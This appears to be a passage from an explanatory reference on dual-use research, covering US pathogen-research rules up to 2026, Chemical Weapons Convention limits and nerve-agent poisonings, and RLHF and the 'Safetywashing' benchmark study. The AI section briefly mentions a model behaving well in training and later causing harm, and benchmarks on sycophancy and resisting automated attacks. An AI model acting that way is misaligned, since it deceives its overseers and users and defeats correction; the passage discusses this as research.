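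Reviewing the proposals that NIH did not refer would be more informative. If independent experts reread 100 of them, chosen at random, and agreed with NIH every time, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unreferred proposals should have been referred. If there were 1,000 such proposals, up to 30 mistakes would still be possible, ten times the number of projects that reached the committee. The experts would also need an agreed standard, since the framework did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant, as GAO found in January 2023.

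### The EcoHealth Alliance grants

One well-known proposal that NIH kept back came from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff decided that nobody could reasonably anticipate that the project would produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. As a precaution, they required EcoHealth to stop the experiments and tell NIH at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

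The health department's inspector general audited three NIH grants to EcoHealth, worth about $8 million, and reported in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. EcoHealth submitted one progress report nearly two years late, and NIH did not follow up on the missing report until then. NIH concluded from that report that virus growth had exceeded the limit. The auditors also found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to meet the condition, and that EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific records NIH wanted from Wuhan. EcoHealth disputed part of this, saying that it had disclosed the relevant results earlier and that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

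These findings reveal little about where COVID-19 came from, since the viruses in the Wuhan studies were only distantly related to the one that causes it, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). But they do expose a weakness in reviewing experiments by their expected results. Even a reasonable forecast can be wrong, so somebody has to compare it with what happens in the laboratory. NIH had set a sensible, measurable limit but failed to pursue the report that would have shown whether the virus had passed it.

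### From wider review to a ban

COVID-19 also made the 2017 definition, which covered only highly virulent pathogens, look too narrow. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that COVID-19 kills a small share of those infected but spreads so easily that it devastated the world. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy with two categories: dual-use research on a much longer list of agents, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for years, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

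Institutions were due to start applying the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025. In an executive order on 5 May, President Trump told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such research, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June NIH told grant holders to check their own projects for anything that met the definition, and said it would not consider requests for exceptions.

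The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* 20 July 2026, and published it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious harm to society. (Only the first of those verbs concerns anyone's intention.) The outcomes include a more harmful or more transmissible agent, resistance to treatments or vaccines, a new range of hosts, and the return of an extinct pathogen. Projects that might produce such an outcome go through these steps:

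1. The lead scientist decides whether the project fits the definition and attests to this in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
2. If the project might fit, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits before applying.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for projects that the scientists failed to flag. If it is considering a flagged project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from producing a banned result.
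4. A single review board for the whole government studies these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's panel reviews it at least once a year. A scientist whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The 2017 committee could accept a dangerous project if the benefits were large enough. The new board's main job is to make sure that a project falls outside the ban. However, a footnote still tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Two experts who expect an experiment to produce the same virus could therefore classify the experiment differently because one thinks the results would be more useful.

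The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", whatever the research is expected to produce. That rule would probably have stopped the Wuhan part of the EcoHealth grant without anyone having to make a forecast about viruses. The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money unless Congress passes a law, and the policy only encourages them to follow similar procedures.

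As of late November 2026, the new system was not fully working. One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to write their guidance, while another gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November, and keeps projects flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for guidance.

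### Where to draw the line

Each set of rules has defined the dangerous work differently:

| Rules | Agents | Expected result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 on a list | Any of seven harmful effects |
| 2017 | Likely causes of a human pandemic | More virulence or easier spread |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Harmful effects, or more pandemic potential |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow |

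ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the latest version "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch disagrees, telling *Science* that officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His criticism carries some weight because he wants stricter controls.

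The projects already on hold show that a broad definition can include work on diseases unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But researchers who want to know how long a new drug will keep working have to study resistance, which is one of the seven outcomes.

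Vaccine and surveillance work has a similar problem. Manufacturers adapt flu strains so that they grow well enough to make vaccine, and surveillance teams test whether existing vaccines protect against new strains. The 2017 framework exempted both activities by name. The 2026 policy includes a promise not to prohibit "essential medical products" but no list of exemptions, so scientists may have to argue case by case that their work could not cause serious harm. 虎嗅网 reported that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The text does not establish that motive, but vague rules and a possible five-year funding ban might well lead scientists to choose other subjects.

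A narrow definition spares most routine work but relies more on researchers' own judgement. Researchers know their projects best, but they risk delay or rejection if they flag them. Even honest researchers can be overconfident in their forecasts. To address this, the 2026 policy includes penalties and allows the board to audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If the board audits 25% at random, a false statement has a 75% chance of going unaudited, and a scientist who makes one a year for three years has a 42% chance that none will be audited. The threat of losing all federal life-science funding may still deter most researchers from making false statements.

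If penalties are severe and the definition is unclear, cautious scientists will flag almost everything, leaving the board less time for the few dangerous projects. The policy helps somewhat by excluding outcomes that experts consider possible but "highly unlikely", although it doesn't specify a probability. Agencies could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples of studies that do and don't meet the definition, including tuberculosis and vaccine studies.

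### Whether the knowledge is worth the risk

Supporters of this research argue that public health agencies need to know which changes would let an animal virus spread among people. Agencies that know this can recognise a dangerous strain in a flock of birds and start on a vaccine early. Laboratories already compare bird flu samples with lists of worrying mutations, some of which came from such research. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the policy's restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

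In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson answers a newspaper commentary in which W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued for research on enhanced pathogens. He accepts that scientists must study dangerous natural viruses, citing a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, where earlier research on the natural virus let scientists reassure the public. But he accuses Lipkin and Fischhoff of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asks for a single case in which the dangerous kind helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

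His challenge is fair but demanding, since a warning list can be useful even if nobody can trace a particular vaccine to it. The better objection is that safer methods might provide much of the same information. Scientists can compare natural strains, use weakened viruses or study parts of a virus that cannot spread on their own. Supporters reply that a part may behave differently from the whole virus, so only an experiment with the whole virus can confirm the prediction. Critics answer that a result in laboratory animals may not hold for people either, and that a list of known mutations will miss a virus that adapts in some other way.

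The two sides are even further apart on the risk of an accident. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such influenza work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, replied in 2015 that the risk in his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of the first estimate is more than three million times higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past infections in American high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier allowed for the extra precautions in his own. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a tiny number, but the calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless or badly trained worker can defeat several at once. Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory is safer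 than average, but his figure relies too heavily on people never making related mistakes.

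## Chemical defence under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Soldiers' masks, suits and detectors have to work against real nerve agents, so some defence laboratories make small amounts of nerve agent to test them. A laboratory that can do this could also make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may make and keep for protection, and provides for inspections to check. Inspectors can weigh stocks and measure vessels, without having to forecast results as reviewers of pathogen research do. These limits and inspections work well against preparations for war but fail against assassination, which needs very little of the chemical.

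### From a purpose to a number

The convention's general purpose criterion allows toxic chemicals only in "types and quantities" that fit a permitted purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), permits protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, law enforcement, and peaceful uses such as industry and medicine.

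Both the type and the quantity of a chemical have to fit the purpose it is held for. A laboratory that tests gas masks has a reason to hold some nerve agent, but not fifty tonnes. A police force may need a lot of tear gas, but it has no use for any amount of nerve agent.

The phrase still leaves room to argue about how much is reasonable. For Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's three lists, the negotiators limited that argument by fixing numbers in advance. The list covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have a history as weapons and little or no permitted use, according to the UK government's inspection guidance (2016).

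The numbers are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, available as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A country may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never have more than one tonne of them in total, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year, whether it makes them, imports them or takes them from old weapons. Production is limited to these places:

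| Place | Purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per country | All four | The national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

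The single small-scale facility may not have production lines set up to run continuously. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. These limits make it hard to switch quickly to mass production, and an inspector can check the volumes without judging the director's intentions.

The Convention restricts protective work most tightly. A university may make just under 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical research without declaring it to the OPCW, but a defence laboratory may not make even one gram for protective work outside the two approved sites. This is sensible because a weapons programme would be most likely to claim that its work was protective.

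A member state has to describe a new facility at least 180 days before the facility starts work. It then reports every year what the facility produced, consumed and stored, and gives a forecast for the coming year, which inspectors can use as a baseline. Member states also file information on their national protective programmes, for which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a separate section.

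At the smaller approved facilities, inspectors must check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". At the single small-scale facility, the stated aim is only to check that the declarations are correct and that the total stays below a tonne. A country that made 900 kilograms to test gas masks would satisfy that aim, but it would break another Part VI rule that strictly limits quantities to those the purpose can justify.

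### Why quantity works against preparations for war

A laboratory can test a filter or a piece of fabric with a small sample of a chemical agent, and soldiers can do much of their training with harmless substitutes. An army that planned to use chemical weapons would need enough agent to cover large areas repeatedly, because most of it would miss its targets.

In 2018 Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, said that research would need only 5 to 10 grams of a nerve agent. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined the treaty in 2013, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. That stock was about 1,300 times the treaty's one-tonne ceiling, which is 100,000 times Üzümcü's upper figure.

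The ceiling is therefore far too high to show whether a country holds only what its protective work needs. It is still useful because no government could prepare for a large chemical war without exceeding it. A quantity limit is less useful for germs because, unlike nerve agents, they reproduce, so a legal sample can be grown into a large stock.

However, inspectors can measure only what they find. Syria declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, seventeen months after Bashar al-Assad lost power, inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. In August they verified the destruction of 42 bombs, all unfilled. Defence24 counts 19 unresolved questions about Syria's original declaration. The quantities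 would have been incriminating whatever explanation Syria gave, but outsiders could not see them until Damascus had a cooperative government.

### Salisbury and the problem of milligrams

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also fell ill. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret. It blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

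British officials asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team collected blood and environmental samples itself and sent them to independent laboratories, which confirmed the British identification of the chemical. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) noted that the chemical was very pure, but did not say who had made or used it.

Üzümcü then told the *New York Times* that the attackers had used perhaps 50 to 100 grams, well above what research would need. The OPCW corrected him, stating that it could not estimate the amount but that it was probably milligrams (BBC's *Russian spy poisoning* reports both statements). The larger amount would have been some evidence against a research explanation, but the correction removed that evidence. If the attackers used 100 milligrams, a 1% inventory error at a laboratory holding 10 grams for research could have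 hidden the loss.

An agent's purity doesn't show whether it was made for defence or for use as a weapon. Karen Pierce, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that no terrorist group could have made an agent of such purity. The purity is decent evidence that a skilled laboratory was involved, but defence laboratories also want pure samples, since impurities could distort a test.

That summer in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess died and her partner Charlie Rowley became seriously ill after they came across a discarded bottle. The OPCW found the same chemical in it, 97 to 98% pure. It could not establish whether both came from one batch, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather, according to its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). A British inquiry later concluded that President Putin must have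 authorised the Salisbury attack, according to WSKG's *5 European nations say Alexei Navalny was poisoned and blame the Kremlin* (2026). The treaty's declarations and stock checks had given no warning of the attack.

### Adding chemicals to the list

The Salisbury agent was not on any of the treaty's lists. It was still illegal as a weapon, because the general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, but nobody had to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. The OPCW inspects some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but only those that produce tens of tonnes a year or more, so a laboratory making a few grams is far below the threshold.

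Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal a month later (Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*). Members adopted versions of both in November 2019. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) describes this as the first update of the list, reached by consensus. The additions, three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, took effect on 7 June 2020.

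Listing a chemical does little to stop a secret laboratory, whose staff will not declare their work, but it changes what an accuser has to prove. If inspectors found an undeclared military laboratory making a gram of a listed agent, they could report a violation without first showing what the gram was for.

Ten weeks after the additions took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. He was taken to a hospital in Berlin, where an OPCW team watched staff take blood and urine samples. Two laboratories found traces of a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones, but the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) states that this agent was not itself on the list. The poisoners may have used what they had rather than picked the agent to get round the new rules, because an assassin gains little from using an unlisted chemical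 when the use is illegal anyway.

Russia's foreign ministry called the finding part of a "pre-planned conspiracy scenario" and suggested that the laboratories had ties to Western militaries, according to Sputnik (2020). Russia discussed a visit by OPCW experts, but the OPCW (2020) wrote in a letter that December that it was still waiting for an answer on the legal terms. In 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under Article IX of the treaty. According to the American government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, Russia never answered them in substance.

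### A toxin and two treaties

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs. The *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) called poisoning "highly likely". The five countries reported Russia to the OPCW and said they were concerned that it had not destroyed all its chemical weapons.

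The five governments relied on their own analyses and, unlike in 2020, did not cite OPCW samples from a living patient. If the identification is right, natural causes are hard to believe, because the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia and the state controlled access to him.

Russia rejected the accusation. Its envoy also argued that the OPCW should not be discussing a toxin, because toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention (Lenta.ru (2026)). Both treaties cover toxins. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and Schedule 1 lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The choice of treaty matters because the biological convention has no inspectors.

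In July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians over the poisoning (Radio Svoboda, 2026). By November the OPCW's executive council had unanimously backed a decision to strengthen its ability to analyse biological toxins. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office had supported doing this through a network of laboratories. Better analysis would help investigators after another poisoning, but it would not reveal the few milligrams of toxin beforehand.

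### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

When routine visits cannot settle a suspicion, any member of the treaty can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country must let the inspectors in, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), so the support of a few allies would not be enough to block it.

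In nearly thirty years, no member has requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years but never requested one there.

One likely reason is that accusers fear an inspection will find nothing. In an invented example, an accuser thinks there is a 50% chance that a site hides a forbidden programme. If the suspected programme is a large stockpile that inspectors would find 80% of the time, a visit that finds nothing should lower the estimate to about 17%. If it is a few milligrams that they would find 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. In both cases, the accused government would claim that the inspectors had cleared it.

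The treaty also allows the host to wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before giving them access inside the site. The host could easily remove a vial in that time, though it would struggle to empty a factory. A state that requests an inspection may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and it may expect a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own sites.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after the chemical attack in Douma. Such a request differs from one for technical assistance, which Britain and Germany used for samples on their own soil. The article questions the choice of one target, and an inspection could have tested the intelligence on that site. Even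 a refusal would have been informative, because Syria had a legal duty to admit the inspectors. But Assad's government already had a record of incomplete declarations, and its officials would have had days to prepare. The first request for a challenge inspection will seem a more serious accusation the longer members wait to make it.

### Drugs in the air as police equipment

The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and some governments wanted to know whether this covered more than tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling it with an aerosol of sedating drugs. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. The forces presumably intended to save the hostages, so the problem could not have been identified by judging their intentions.

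On 1 December 2021, the treaty's members decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the initiative, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), relies on a finding by the organisation's scientific advisers that the margin between an effective and a harmful dose can be very small, because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to act fast.

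The decision applies the word "types" in the treaty's phrase "types and quantities". Members agreed that spraying these drugs is unsuitable for policing, and they did not have to show that any police force was lying about its purpose. A government that equips itself to spray them can therefore no longer explain this as policing.

Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that it contradicted the treaty and did not name the chemicals, adding that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and other fields (TASS). The second objection is weak, because the decision concerns only one way of using the drugs and leaves other permitted purposes alone. But this also leaves a gap, because a military laboratory could still say that it was studying the drugs to protect its own soldiers. Most of the drugs are not on Schedule 1, so the one-tonne ceiling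 would not apply. The American government said it had pushed for the decision partly because it suspected Iran and Russia of developing such drugs for offensive use.

Tear gas raises the opposite difficulty. Police forces can lawfully hold large amounts of it, but the treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, so a violation shows in where the gas is used rather than in its type or quantity. In November 2026 Ukraine published a report accusing Russian forces of using these agents on the battlefield. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, a British speech to the treaty's members, said that OPCW staff had confirmed the report's methodology and called for the organisation to identify those responsible. Russia's envoy called the charges groundless and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself,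 according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

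## Human-feedback training and AI safety benchmarks

AI companies employ researchers to make their systems safer, and outsiders have to judge whether that work also makes the systems more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method. Safety researchers developed it so that AI systems would do what people want, and companies then used it to build chatbots that millions of people use. As with the W76's fuze, people agree on most of the facts but judge them against different baselines.

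### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The result, known as a base model, contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text instead of answering it. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may add three more requests for recipes, because lists like that are common online. Developers who use RLHF then take three further steps:

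1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many new requests. Contractors rank the answers, and the developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The first model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

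In the usual version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A one-point lead in reward score means a 73% chance that people will prefer that answer, and a two-point lead means 88%. In the third step, developers also subtract a penalty if the model's answers drift too far from those it gave after the first step. Without the penalty, the model could produce odd text that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

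In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, used an early version of human-feedback training to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip, and about 900 comparisons were enough. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. The researchers expected the same difficulty with much of what people want from AI, and a powerful system that pursued a badly written goal could do serious damage. Their work was an early example of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

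In 2022, OpenAI reported its best-known result on human-feedback training. Raters preferred answers from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained with human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the largest human-feedback model, this extra training used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3's original training had needed.

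Some of the improvement was in safety. The new models made up facts about half as often when the answer should have come from a supplied text, and produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful. But OpenAI found no clear progress on tests of bias, and scores on several standard academic tests fell until the researchers adjusted the method.

Whether RLHF advanced capability depends on how capability is measured. The models performed about as well as before on academic tests, but ordinary users could do far more with them, and customers were paying for that. Under this reference's definition, a system that does its users' tasks markedly better has advanced in capability, even if it has learned few new facts.

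### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Google and Microsoft were soon racing to put similar products on the market. Some people who worried about AI risk concluded that safety researchers had given the industry what it needed to turn language models into a business.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix the obvious problems.

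A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting the race and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Both claims are too strong. OpenAI's own tests in 2022 count against Christiano's, since raters preferred models that had gone through all three steps to models that had only imitated good answers. The commenter gave no calculation for the $10 billion and left out other differences between the two products. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model than GPT-3 and let anyone use it for free. It had also made models that follow instructions the default for its business customers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and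 that change drew much less attention. The free public release probably explains a good part of what the commenter credits to RLHF.

According to another comment on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, somebody else would have built the method anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so he would probably have tried RLHF or something just as good. If so, the safety researchers are responsible only for bringing the method forward by some months.

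The argument that RLHF would have arrived eventually without the safety researchers is reasonable, but it reduces the benefits attributable to them as well as the harm. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without them, they can take credit for only a year of safer chatbots. A defender who discounts the harm this way but counts the whole benefit is using two different baselines.

Christiano also thought the work was worth doing for its own sake. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge the consequences of its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. RLHF is a basic version of this. It has known weaknesses. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and an AI might behave well in training and later cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Researchers can study these weaknesses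 better with a working version. But Christiano did not claim that all research on RLHF was good, and he rejected a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

Some defenders of human-feedback training add that a model's abilities exist even if it is too hard to use for people to notice them. They argue that companies would have discovered these abilities eventually, and that the jump might then have been more abrupt. Others blame the launch of ChatGPT more than the research behind it. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, had trained a similar assistant before then and used it for research without attracting much attention. The same training method can therefore affect the industry quite differently depending on what a company does with the resulting model.

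### Capabilities externalities

An economist would call the possible effect of RLHF on the AI race an externality, meaning a side effect that falls on people outside the transaction. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general ability that come about as a side effect of work on a safety goal. By general ability they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making good sequences of decisions. (The "X-risk" in the title is existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential.)

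In a comparison of three imaginary models, B and C are both safer than A. B is as capable as A, so it is a clear improvement. C is harder to judge because it is also more capable, and a more capable system may avoid some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

Training on users' preferences is one of their examples of a safety goal with predictable side effects, because "users prefer smarter models". Another is truthfulness, which combines accuracy (holding correct beliefs), calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty (reporting what one believes). They advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty, because any developer wants more accuracy.

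One proposal is for researchers to measure both how much a new method improves the safety goal and how much it changes ordinary performance. In one test, its proponents looked at systems that detect unusual inputs. More accurate image-recognition models were generally better at detecting such inputs, but some methods improved detection without raising accuracy, so researchers could make progress on safety alone.

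### A form that researchers fill in themselves

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire of fifteen items, the X-risk sheet, for researchers to attach to their papers. Six items concern the balance between safety and capability. The researcher has to explain why the work helps safety more than capability, and then to name a way in which it might speed up general capabilities. There are also four boxes to tick if:

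- the work advances tasks that belong to ordinary capabilities research;
- it helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning;
- the skill it studies goes with general intelligence or education in people;
- it improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them.

The form makes researchers think about side effects they might have ignored, and readers can dispute the written answers. But the researchers grade their own work and have a strong incentive to grade it favourably.

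One worked example covers a paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and others on Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, the team had changed a widely used software library to generate language-model text faster. They admit on the completed form that "this contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box for general goals empty, even though it explicitly includes efficiency. They explain that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered similar speed.

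The box is for recording whether the work helps with general goals at all, but they answered whether the help was large enough to matter. They may well be right about the size of the effect, but someone who read only the boxes would think the project had no such side effect.

American pathogen researchers also classify their own projects under the 2026 policy, but a government board can audit up to a quarter of their statements, and false statements carry penalties. The X-risk sheet has no such audits or penalties. Having an independent reviewer tick the sheet's boxes before seeing the researchers' choices would at least show how often the two disagree.

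### Ranking models to detect safetywashing

Two years later Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, that tried to replace such judgements with measurement. In the group's paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), they studied benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. By safetywashing they mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks made this easy, because any larger model would score better on them.

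Their method has three steps:

1. Test many models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This keeps a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the rest.
2. Find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the twelve rescaled scores that varies most from model to model (with the weights fixed to a standard overall size). Each model's total is its capability score.
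3. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score is safer. Then calculate the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

They did this separately for 27 base models and 26 chat models, which had been trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. The first component captured 78.3% of the variation in scores among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. This means that a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at mathematics too, so one number summarises general ability fairly well.

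A rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models. If no two models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For five invented models, the calculation goes like this:

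| Model | Capability score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1.0 | 2 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2.0 | 4 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 65 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. But five models are far too few for a reliable estimate. If model E had scored 35 on safety instead of 65, the correlation would have been −0.1. And if the two qualities were unrelated, five models would still show a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen.

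Some of the results for real chat models are:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
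| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and two American university entrance tests in mathematics correlate at about 81.5%. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people, or an AI judge standing in for them, like a model's answers. MT-Bench correlates with general capability more strongly than many capability benchmarks correlate with each other.

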